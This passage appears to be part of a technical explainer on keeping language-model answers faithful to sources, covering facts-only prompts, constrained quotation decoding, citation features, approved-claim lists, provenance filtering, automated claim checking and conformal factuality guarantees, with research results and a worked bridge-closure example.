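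The table gives the average percentage of each answer, with the ordinary prompt first. The "misleading answer" is $5.15 in the Nebraska example.

| Passages supplied | Answer the context-faithful prompt requires | Correct answer | Misleading answer | "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Correct | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out-of-scope only | Insufficient information | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
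| False only | Misleading answer | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Correct and out-of-scope | Correct | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| Correct and false | Insufficient information | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

The first row covers all the questions. The other rows include only questions that a model had already answered correctly with no passage, so a wrong answer in those rows shows the influence of the passages. For the last two rows, the model also had to answer correctly when given only the correct passage.

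The tradeoff is clearest with the out-of-scope passage, where the stricter prompt cut misleading answers by about 14 percentage points but also cut correct answers by about 50. Abstaining was the right response under the instruction, because a 1998 wage doesn't document a 1997 one. But a user who just wanted to know the wage would have been better off with the ordinary prompt more often than not.

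When a model was given only the false passage, the instruction offered almost no protection, and it wasn't meant to. Obeying it meant answering $5.15, so more obedience would have made the result worse.

The stricter prompt also lowered accuracy by 7.4 points when the correct passage was the only one. Refusals explain less than one point of that drop. For most of the lost correct answers, the models instead chose options that the passage didn't support at all. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did worst, with 78% and 81% correct, while the other four models stayed above 90%. The longer instruction seems to have confused some models on otherwise easy questions.

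Compliance varied even more when the passages conflicted. Gemma-3-12B chose "Insufficient information" 99% of the time, as the prompt required, but Qwen3-32B did so only 7% of the time. A developer who tested a facts-only prompt on one model would learn little about how another model would respond.

Wang and colleagues changed several things in the prompt at once, so their results can't show which clause had which effect. The models also had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare and screen the questions, but did not test either model on them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested small, fast models, and Canedo tested models only up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is still unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to a facts-only instruction, and they may well handle it better.

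### Asking for an accurate summary

Many users ask for accuracy without mentioning speculation or sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that asking for accuracy can make summaries less accurate. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the originals.

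A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without limits, gave the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One original abstract, for example, reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary names the right drug and patients but omits the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

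Adding an instruction that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models that received it, compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference.

The effect varied between models. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The newer models produced these totals:

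| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They didn't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Part of the difficulty may be that "inaccuracies" is vague. A model could get every name and number right and still turn "was associated with" into "is associated with", which many readers wouldn't call an inaccuracy.

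Peters and Chin-Yee count that change of tense because a past-tense result describes the people in the study, while a present-tense one seems to apply to everyone like them. Some of the changes they counted are probably harmless. In an email quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says a generalisation can look benign or even helpful until the reader notices it has changed the meaning of the research.

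This result shows that developers can't assume an accuracy instruction will improve a model's summaries. But the researchers tried only one such instruction, on models from March 2025 or earlier, so others may not make summaries worse.

Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, had a larger effect than the instruction. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most chatbot websites don't let users change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers could automatically add an instruction to report scientific results in the past tense, which would give the model a specific feature of the text to preserve. They did not test whether this works.

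## Building answers from quotations and approved claims

Developers can restrict what goes into a model's answers instead of relying on it to follow an instruction. In the strictest systems, software copies passages from the sources and the model writes nothing that the reader sees. Looser systems let the model pick out phrases, write its own sentences around quotations, or reword a list of pre-approved claims. Some of these systems can guarantee that certain words occur in a source, but those words may still be irrelevant, incomplete, out of context or wrong.

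### Copying passages with software

A model can choose a passage without retyping it. It reads a set of numbered passages and outputs a number. Ordinary software then displays the passage with that number, so the model cannot change a date or drop a "not".

The programmer Simon Willison describes Matt Yeung's version of this idea, Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies quotations from the sources and places them with the answer. The model still writes the answer itself, so only the quotations are guaranteed to match the sources.

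Copying whole passages keeps most of the context, but it leaves readers to work out most of the answer themselves, and it copies any errors in the source.

### Extracting the relevant words

A system can shorten the passages by showing only the relevant parts. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a library of more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. The system retrieves passages for a query, and an extraction model marks the text most useful for answering it. The answer consists only of that text, word for word.

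The paper's full title calls this "hallucination-free question answering". That is fair if hallucination means text the model made up, but the system can still return the wrong text. To measure how well it selects text, the researchers took 20 queries with five retrieved passages each and marked the relevant words by hand. Only 47 of the 100 passages contained anything relevant.

They then scored each extractor by F1, which measures the overlap between the words it chose and the marked words. The best extractor, a small model with 150 million parameters trained for the task on labels from a larger model, scored 53.6%. The best general language model they tested scored 48.7%.

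Part of the shortfall arises because the task is hard for people. One query asked when a parsing algorithm treats two sequences as equivalent. The researchers had generated it from a 1991 paper that gives three such conditions, but the search missed that paper and returned passages from four others, all about similar algorithms and similarly worded. The annotators had to read each passage closely to judge its relevance, and accepted two. They kept one sentence from the first, about 2% of its text, and 76% of the second.

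A user would therefore have received exact quotations from real papers, but none from the paper that prompted the question. Recski and colleagues concede that a reliable judgement might need an expert in parsing. Their test is also small, and software wrote the queries, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the system would serve real researchers.

### Forcing quotations to be exact

Most users want a readable answer with some quotations in it. Asking a model to include quotations doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because it generates them the same way as the rest of its text. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to put quoted evidence in square brackets. Between 37% and 96% of the bracketed text appeared word for word in the source, depending on the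 model and the questions.

In one case the source described a test "open to anyone", and the model quoted it as "anyone in the general public". The meaning is close, but a reader would wrongly take the words as the source's own. A model's confidence doesn't help find such errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that, in tests, small open models produced invented citations with more confidence than real ones.

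The method that Signé and colleagues published in September 2026, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, makes an inexact quotation nearly impossible. It intervenes while the model is choosing each token:

1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which switches on extraction mode.
2. Software takes the sequence S that the model has written since the bracket and searches the retrieved passages C for it. It lists every token that follows S somewhere in those passages:

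   F(S, C) = { v : S followed by v is a continuous stretch of some passage in C }

3. The model computes its usual score l(v) for every token in its vocabulary. The software keeps the scores of the listed tokens and of the closing bracket, and replaces all the others:

   l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F(S, C) or v is "]", and −∞ otherwise

4. The software converts the scores to probabilities, which gives every token outside the list a probability of zero, and picks the next token.
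5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model closes the bracket and returns to free writing. If the passage runs out first, the software closes the bracket itself.

Suppose a source gives the start of the Space Race as August 2, 1955, and the model has written "The Space Race began on [August". It can only continue with "2," or close the bracket, so it can't skip to "1955" or write "July", even if it assigns those tokens a high probability.

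With this constraint, between 98.1% and 100% of the quotations were exact. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as a single token, so extraction mode never started. On the longest texts, the searching increased answer times from 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without the constraint to about 6 to 6.6 seconds with it.

Exact copying doesn't guarantee that the model quotes the right passage. On questions about aviation and space, quotations from one model, Qwen3-4B, matched the reference answer exactly 40.0% of the time with the constraint and 39.7% without it. Even one extra word counted as a miss. The largest improvement was for Mistral Nemo on medical questions, from 30.9% to 41.5%. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still chooses what to quote.

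The model can also write anything outside the brackets. If the council notice contains the phrase "cracks in two bearings", the model could write "Corrosion caused the [cracks in two bearings]" and pass. It can also close the bracket just before a qualification that changes the meaning.

### A citation feature for developers

Anthropic offers a looser arrangement to developers who build on its Claude models, described in its *Citations* documentation. Software first splits each document into sentences. Claude then answers in its own words and adds references, in a standard format, to the sentences it relied on. The software converts each reference into a location and copies the text from there.

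In the documentation's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the two colours, Claude gives both, with a citation for each. The grass citation points to characters 0 to 20 of the document, and the sky citation points to characters 20 to 36. Each citation includes the full sentence.

Anthropic's *Cite your sources* includes an older prompt that tells Claude to find and print relevant quotations before it answers. The company now recommends its built-in citations feature instead. An earlier version of the documentation explained that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" because software extracts the quoted text. Anthropic also says the feature won't cite a document that developers didn't supply.

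These guarantees apply only to the citations that appear. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that Claude will return every value a developer requests from a document, or a citation for each one, so the developer has to check for both. Claude may give few or no citations when asked only for structured data. It can also read a developer's background notes about a document but can't cite them, so the notes may influence an answer without appearing among its sources.

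A claim can also go further than the source it correctly cites. Claude could write "The bridge closed because of the cracks" and cite the right sentence about the inspection in the council notice, even though that sentence uses "after" rather than "because of".

### When a real quotation doesn't support the answer

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, measured how often quotations fail to support the answers beside them. This was part of a privacy study of how much an outsider could work out about a company from its public records. Al Ameen used 16 invented companies, each with a set of public documents and a hidden file of true facts, and 128 questions about each company, for a total of 2,048 answer slots.

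Al Ameen compared four language models with an analyser that answers questions without a language model. The models received all of a company's public documents and were told to answer only from those documents, give exact quotations, and reply "UNDETERMINED" if the evidence was insufficient. In the analyser, a small neural network marks phrases in the documents, and fixed rules calculate answers from those phrases. For its best-supported answers, the analyser issues a certificate that records the phrases and the rule, so anyone can rerun the calculation.

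The table covers the analyser's certified answers and the language models' answers in which every quotation was exact. Precision is the share of right answers among those marked right or wrong, so it leaves out cases that the scoring software couldn't resolve.

| System | Answers | Right | Wrong | Unresolved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying analyser | 54 | 42 | 3 | 9 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 54 | 20 | 23 | 73% |
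| Llama 3.1 8B | 204 | 98 | 78 | 28 | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 397 | 156 | 158 | 83 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 233 | 90 | 93 | 50 | 49% |

Many of the right answers had poor support too. In a blind audit, judges read each answer with the documents it cited and decided whether the citation established the answer. Among right answers with exact quotations, the citation did so in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini, 42 of 156 for Mistral, 27 of 90 for Gemma and 3 of 98 for Llama.

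This happens because a model can guess well. One question is whether the company is preparing to raise money from investors. Most companies aren't, so "no" is a good guess, but companies rarely publish anything that confirms it. The audit found a correct "no" whose evidence was a real but unrelated sentence about the previous year's accounts.

The same guess can look convincing when it is wrong. In an interview, the finance chief of one invented company says about capital, "I don't have anything to announce there." The hidden file shows that the company was preparing a funding round, so a "no" presented with that quotation would seem well documented but be false.

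A language model writes its answer and its quotation in one stream of text, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the quotation. An entailment check could afterwards reject some answers that don't follow. The analyser avoids the problem by calculating the answer from the quoted phrases, but its rules can be wrong. Before Al Ameen corrected it, one rule extracted a company headcount of 400 from a statement that salary letters were going out to "around 400 of the team". The headcount was actually 450, but the phrase was genuine and the certificate reran without error.

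The 93% figure needs context because the analyser certified answers for only 2.6% of the slots, and every language model gave more right answers than it did. Al Ameen had also read these companies' documents many times while building the analyser, whereas the language models had no such preparation. When another model wrote new articles that stated facts in unfamiliar wording, a frozen version of the analyser recovered only 38 of the 233 facts, though it got none wrong. The study also counted an answer as right only if it agreed with the hidden file, so a model could report a document accurately and still lose a point.

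The language models did much better when the documents contained the answers. Al Ameen repeated the audit after adding 64 articles that plainly stated many of the missing facts. The quotation now established the right answer in 90% of cases for Gemini, 74% for Mistral and Gemma, and 48% for Llama. Much of the earlier trouble therefore came from questions the documents couldn't answer. The models should have abstained on those questions but often produced a quotation instead.

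### Rewriting a fixed list of claims

A developer can also control which claims a model makes without requiring exact words. In one version, called Precise Information Control, the model receives an instruction, such as a request for a biography, and a list of approved claims. It may use only those claims but may phrase them however it likes.

The task has two settings. In the full setting, the model must include every claim on the list. In the partial setting, it may choose the relevant ones. To score a response, software splits it into claims, and a language model judges whether each has an equivalent on the list. If C is the list and C′ is the set of claims in the response, then:

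Precision = (number of claims in C′ that C supports) / (number of claims in C′)

Recall = (number of claims in C that C′ supports) / (number of claims in C)

Precision falls when the response adds something, and recall falls when it leaves something out. The full setting uses F1, which combines the two, and the partial setting uses precision alone.

He and colleagues built eight tests. Six use the full setting: three sets of biographies and three sets of long answers to questions from Reddit users and experts. The other two, answering questions from long documents and summarising BBC news articles, use the partial setting. The table gives average scores as percentages. "Perfect" is the share of responses that scored 100%.

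| Model | F1, full | Perfect F1 | Precision, partial | Perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
| PIC-LM (Llama 3.1 8B after training) | 91.0 | 28.0 | 93.3 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 16.3 | 86.2 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 67.7 |

According to the paper's summary, leading models "still intrinsically hallucinate in over 70% of outputs". This figure comes from the perfect F1 column, and a perfect F1 requires a model to omit no claims as well as invent none. The 70% can therefore include responses that invented nothing. For example, if a model receives 20 claims, includes 19 and adds none, its precision is 100%, but its recall is 95% and its F1 is about 97%, so the response is counted as a hallucination.

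Long lists make a perfect score much harder. GPT-4o achieved one on 47.3% of one set of Reddit questions, with about 12 claims each, but on 7.7% of the biographies with about 50 claims each. The partial tests are a better measure of how often models add claims, because they don't count omissions. On those tests, about a third of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one claim that the checker couldn't match to the list, even though the model was given all the permitted content.

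These models are old, and there seem to be no published results on these tests for the leading models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

#### How the training worked

Training can improve this skill in a small model. To build PIC-LM, He et al. first trained Llama 3.1 8B on example responses that kept closely to a list of claims. This alone raised its average F1 from 69.1% to 81.9%.

For the second stage, the researchers randomly deleted claims from each list and had the model write a new response from the remaining claims. The original response is better for the full list because the new one omits claims, while the new response is better for the shortened list because the original includes claims that are no longer approved. They trained the model to prefer the better response for each list, so that it learned to follow the list it was given.

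They used only one of the two comparisons for each example and chose it with this score:

σ( log p(original | instruction) / L − log p(new | instruction) / L )

Here p is the probability that a reference model assigns to the last L tokens of a response given only the instruction, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A high score suggests that the deletions left the new response a poor answer to the instruction. The researchers therefore used the full list and preferred the original response when the score was above a set threshold, and used the shortened list and preferred the new response when it was below.

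The second stage brought the average F1 to 91.0%. A large part of the overall gain comes from one test in which the claims are deliberately false. For instance, the model has to write a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics, using a list of claims to match. The original Llama model scored 23.7% on this test and PIC-LM scored 81.0%. Without this test, the average still rises from about 78% to 93%.

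Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% on the false biographies because it consistently refused to write them. The low score is correct as a measure of grounding, but a user who wanted true statements would prefer the refusal. He and colleagues warn that PIC-LM is more likely than an ordinary model to produce false or harmful content if someone puts such content in its list of approved claims.

#### Where the list comes from

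A program could get a perfect score by printing the list of claims unchanged. When He and colleagues tried this, a grading model gave the responses 2.01 out of 5 for following instructions, compared with 3.92 for PIC-LM. Rewriting the claims is therefore useful, but the truth of the result depends on who or what approved them.

In one experiment, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, drafted answers to requests such as naming people in a given occupation who were born in a given place. It checked each claim in its draft by answering questions about it several times and taking the majority answer. A smaller model then wrote the final response from the claims that passed this check. With PIC-LM as the writer, 86.0% of the claims in the final responses were true according to a Google search, compared with 65.9% for the original Llama 8B. PIC-LM's responses were more accurate because it kept more closely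 to the claims it was given, most of which were true.

### Labelling sources or filtering them out

A developer who distrusts some of the material, such as summaries written by another AI system, can label it for the model or remove it before the model reads anything. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared these approaches in a small pilot study in October 2026.

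The experiment used 32 short cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had given permission to share something. Each case included an original record with the correct answer, plus one or five copies of an AI-written summary that contradicted the record. The model's instructions always gave priority to original records. In the unlabelled version, the model saw all the text without structured information about its origin. In the labelled version, each item carried its type and origin. In the filtered version, software removed the summaries and left the labelled records.

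The researchers asked each question twice, with the answer options in a different order each time, which gives 64 answers per condition. The table shows how many were correct.

| Input | No summary added | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Labelled | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Filtered | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The labels seemed to help when nothing contradicted the record. With five copies of the false summary, each labeled as a summary, the model got 32 of 64 answers right, the score expected from random guessing. Filtering necessarily kept the score at 45, because the model received the same input each time. It still got 19 answers wrong from clean records.

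Alpay and Alpay are careful not to overgeneralize this result. They tested one very small model, with half a billion parameters, on cases built from templates. Even with clean, labelled records, swapping the answer options changed the model's answer in 19 of the 32 cases, so it was hardly reading the records reliably. A larger model might follow the labels far better. Alpay and Alpay also assumed that every label was correct, whereas a real system would first have to work out which web pages summarize others.

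Filtering can also hide disagreement between sources, which this pilot couldn't show because everything the filter removed was false. A filter that kept only official documents about the Millbrook bridge would remove the newspaper's closure date, so the user wouldn't learn that anyone had reported a different date.

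## Checking each claim after the answer is written

A developer can also let the model write freely and check the draft afterwards, claim by claim. But a language model usually performs most of the checking steps too, and each step can go wrong.

### From FActScore to Claimify

Researchers first built these tools to score models rather than to correct their answers. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into short statements called atomic facts and compares each with Wikipedia. Song and colleagues point out that FActScore treats every statement as checkable and leaves pronouns in place. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which is little use as a search query because it doesn't name him.

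SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead and adds a step that rewrites vague references. It still splits text too finely, producing claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". These can raise an answer's score without showing whether the answer is accurate.

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published later that year, extracts only verifiable claims. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, to fill in missing names. It then uses each claim as a search query and gives up to ten results to a language model, which counts the claim as supported only if the results support every part of it.

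Human annotators applied these rules to 320 claims from chatbot answers. They judged 55% supported and fewer than 3% contradicted. Most of the others were inconclusive because the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. VeriScore puts inconclusive and contradicted claims in a single "unsupported" category, so an "unsupported" verdict rarely means that the search results contradicted the claim.

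Claimify, the 2025 tool from Metropolitansky and Larson, only extracts claims and leaves the search and the verdict to other software. It has four stages: it splits the answer into sentences with their context, selects the verifiable content, resolves ambiguity, and divides each sentence into claims. When its developers compared the tools on 396 chatbot answers, they also scored the extracted claims, using GPT-4o to run every tool:

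| Measure (%) | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that the original text entails | 96.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Verifiable details captured | 87.4 | 56.1 | 87.6 |
| Unverifiable details kept out | 26.2 | 96.9 | 88.8 |
| Accuracy over all details | 74.6 | 64.7 | 87.9 |

The first row measures whether a tool extracted what the answer said, not whether the answer was true. The second row matters more for a facts-only system because any detail the tool misses goes unchecked. Claimify missed about one verifiable detail in eight. GPT-4o also graded the results, although the developers agreed with most of the grades they reviewed by hand.

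### Checking the Millbrook answer

Suppose the system has read the three Millbrook documents and drafts this answer:

> The bridge closed on 3 March because an inspection found cracks in two bearings. Both were corroded, which shows why regular maintenance matters. Residents blame lorries, which caused the cracks.

The software first splits the draft into three sentences. It keeps the user's question and the neighbouring sentences with each one, since "Both were corroded" is unclear on its own.

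Next, a language model drops the parts that no evidence could prove or disprove. Here it should remove "which highlights the importance of regular maintenance". It could also mistake "Residents blame lorries" for an opinion and remove it, even though the newspaper reports it.

The model then makes each sentence understandable by itself. "Both were corroded" becomes "Both cracked bearings of the Millbrook road bridge were corroded." Claimify makes such a change only if readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It puts square brackets around details it inferred from the context, so that readers can see what it added.

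Rewriting can lose a qualifier. If "Residents blame lorries" becomes "Lorries are to blame", the checker will find no support for it and may delete an accurate sentence. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about animal health, examined 120 passages that the tool had split and found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits barely changed the scores.

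The model can now divide the sentences into claims:

1. The bridge closed on 3 March.
2. An inspection found cracks in two bearings.
3. The bridge closed because of the cracks.
4. Both cracked bearings were corroded.
5. Residents blame lorries.
6. Lorries caused the cracks.

The third claim, the causal link expressed by "because", is the easiest to miss. If a model splits the first sentence into only a date and an inspection, both claims pass because the council notice supports them, and the causal link stays in the answer unchecked.

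*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when sentences were left whole, checkers often approved a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), one version of a scientific claim had a gene variant "delaying" the degeneration of certain nerve cells, and an otherwise identical version had it "causing" the degeneration. A checker that read each version whole accepted both. After the software separated the ending of each version from the rest, the checker gave the two versions different verdicts.

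Splitting therefore helps if the causal link is kept as a separate claim and checked against its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) similarly proposes that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each part and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead uses the full claim as context when scoring the evidence for each part, because heavy splitting removes that context.

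The software now searches the documents for evidence on each claim. If it fetches only the council notice for the claim about corrosion, the checker will mark the claim as unsupported, because the notice mentions cracks but not corrosion. The claim is true, and the engineer's report contains it. A similar error can occur within one document. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that giving the checker only the opening of a long passage makes the rate of unsupported claims look several times higher.

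A checker can also approve a claim because the search found the wrong passage. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a tool that shortens a description of a man named Miller from "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "an architect". A search then finds a building architect with the same name, and the checker approves the claim using evidence about the wrong man.

With the right passages, the verdicts and repairs would be:

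| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on 3 March | Council notice; the newspaper gives 5 March | Supported, with a conflict | Attribute the date to the council |
| Cracks in two bearings | Council notice | Supported | Keep |
| Closed because of the cracks | Council notice has only "after" | Not stated | Change "because" to "after" |
| Both cracked bearings corroded | Engineer's report | Supported | Keep |
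| Residents blame lorries | Newspaper | Supported | Keep |
| Lorries caused the cracks | Engineer's report leaves the cause open | Unsupported | Replace with the engineer's finding |

The last verdict is "unsupported" rather than "contradicted" because the cause is undetermined and could still be lorries. This distinction is hard for automated judges. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert and a language-model judge disagreed most often about whether evidence contradicted a claim or just did not mention it. The project's software overrode 2.3% of the judge's "refuted" verdicts because the judge's explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention".

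The corrected answer would read, "According to the council, the bridge closed on 3 March after an inspection found cracks in two bearings. Both bearings were corroded. Residents blame lorries, but an engineer says the cause of the cracks is undetermined."

A system can also correct a citation without changing the sentence. Goo and colleagues built one that searches the other retrieved passages when a cited passage fails the check. In their example, a model wrote that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage saying only that some software learns from sensitive data. Their system found another passage that described the attacks, confirmed that it supported the sentence, and moved the citation. If no passage works, the system flags the sentence for a person to review. In real answers, most unsupported claims were flagged because the retrieved passages included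 no better source.

### How well automated judges recognise support

The procedure depends on the judge, the model that decides whether a passage supports a claim. A developer can use a general language model or a small one trained for the task. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a small judge with 4 billion parameters. It reads a document and a claim, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", and writes a justification that cites the document. The researchers trained it on about 75,000 examples that larger models had written and filtered.

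HalluGuard's developers report its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. HalluGuard scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved documents, and 75.7% across the full collection of 11 datasets. GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, scored 84.3% and 75.9%. HalluGuard's training added little on RAGTruth, where the same model scored 83.7% without it.

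A judge with that accuracy could do more harm than good to a fairly reliable answer. Suppose the sources support 90 of an answer's 100 claims, and the judge is right 76% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would reject about 8 of the 10 unsupported claims but also about 22 of the 90 supported ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. A real judge may be better at one kind of claim than the other. Some of the test labels may also be wrong, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found both ambiguous and mislabelled examples in fact-checking benchmarks.

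Newer general models often reach the same verdicts as people when checking claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators each agreed with a language-model judge on about nine in ten of 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two annotators and found 80% to 95% agreement. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement.

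*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, on which AI judges made more mistakes. The test used a long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them deliberately corrupted. One claim was altered to describe a Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook describes it as infinite. The eight judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the blatant ones, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Their F1 scores for recognising support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and more expensive models were not reliably better judges.

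That test used one artificial report. Six language models drafted the correct labels, which a person then reviewed, and two of those models also served as judges. Judges can also be too lenient. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges accepted claims that went beyond the cited passage.

Goo and colleagues had five judges check the same AI-written research summaries, and the share of citations found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on how strict the judge was. On claims that people had already labelled, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported ones but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. When one judge marked a citation unsupported, another called it supported 60% to 80% of the time. A company that advertises a low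 rate of unsupported claims may therefore just be using a lenient judge.

Errors may also be more common on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details. In the Millbrook answer, the claim that directly answers the question is the one about why the bridge closed.

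### The odds for a long answer

A user usually wants the whole answer to be right, which is much harder than getting most claims right. If each claim is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n claims are right is:

P(all right) = pⁿ

If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is entirely right 82% of the time, and one with thirty claims 55% of the time.

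The independence assumption is doubtful. Claims in the same answer often rely on the same documents, and each claim the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. If the Millbrook system retrieved a report about a different bridge, most of its claims would be wrong. Questions also vary in difficulty. If the model is always right about claims on half of all topics and right 96% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 98%, but 65% of thirty-claim answers would now be entirely right.

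If 98% of the claims in a set of thirty-claim answers are correct, the share of answers without errors can be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It is 98% if all the errors fall in 2% of the answers, which are wrong throughout, and 40% if no answer contains more than one error. The accuracy of single claims therefore leaves the reliability of whole answers very uncertain, and a developer has to measure whole answers directly.

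Errors are more plausibly independent across separate attempts at the same question. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, assume independence only for repeated runs that each start in a fresh conversation. If each run is independently right with probability p, all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A person or another system must still pick out the right answer, and repetition can't help with a question the model always gets wrong.

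### Deleting claims to reach a target

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to control how often whole answers are right without assuming that errors are independent. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a safety margin for new cases. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, such as 20%, and the software deletes the least certain claims until the remaining answer should be error-free at least 80% of the time.

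The developer sets the margin with a calibration set, which is a group of n questions whose answers people have checked claim by claim:

1. The model answers each question, and software splits the answers into claims.
2. The software gives each claim a confidence score. The best scoring method in the experiments had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained the claim.
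3. For each answer i, the software records rᵢ, the highest score of any wrong claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only correct claims.
4. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

   k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 25 calibration questions and α = 0.2, k is 21. For a new question, the method deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and joins the rest into an answer.

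The guarantee is:

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

It holds because a new question from the same mix as the calibration questions has its own unknown r, which is equally likely to fall at any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that this r is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration value is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

The guarantee is an average over similar questions and over possible calibration sets. At an 80% target, up to one answer in five may still contain an error, with no indication of which ones do. Answers about obscure people could fail far more often than answers about famous ones, as long as the average holds. The meaning of "correct" also depends on the standard used by the people who checked the calibration answers. In these experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as acceptable.

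In tests on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, the method raised the share of biographies with no errors from 25–30% to 80%, but it had to delete about half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no errors by 15 percentage points. For maths problems, deleting only about a tenth produced a similar gain.

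One biography described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a political activist and historian and covered his exile, party, campaigns and specialism. The filtered version gave his years of birth and death and called him a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. Mohri and Hashimoto say the filter removed the falsehoods, but a reader would learn very little about him.

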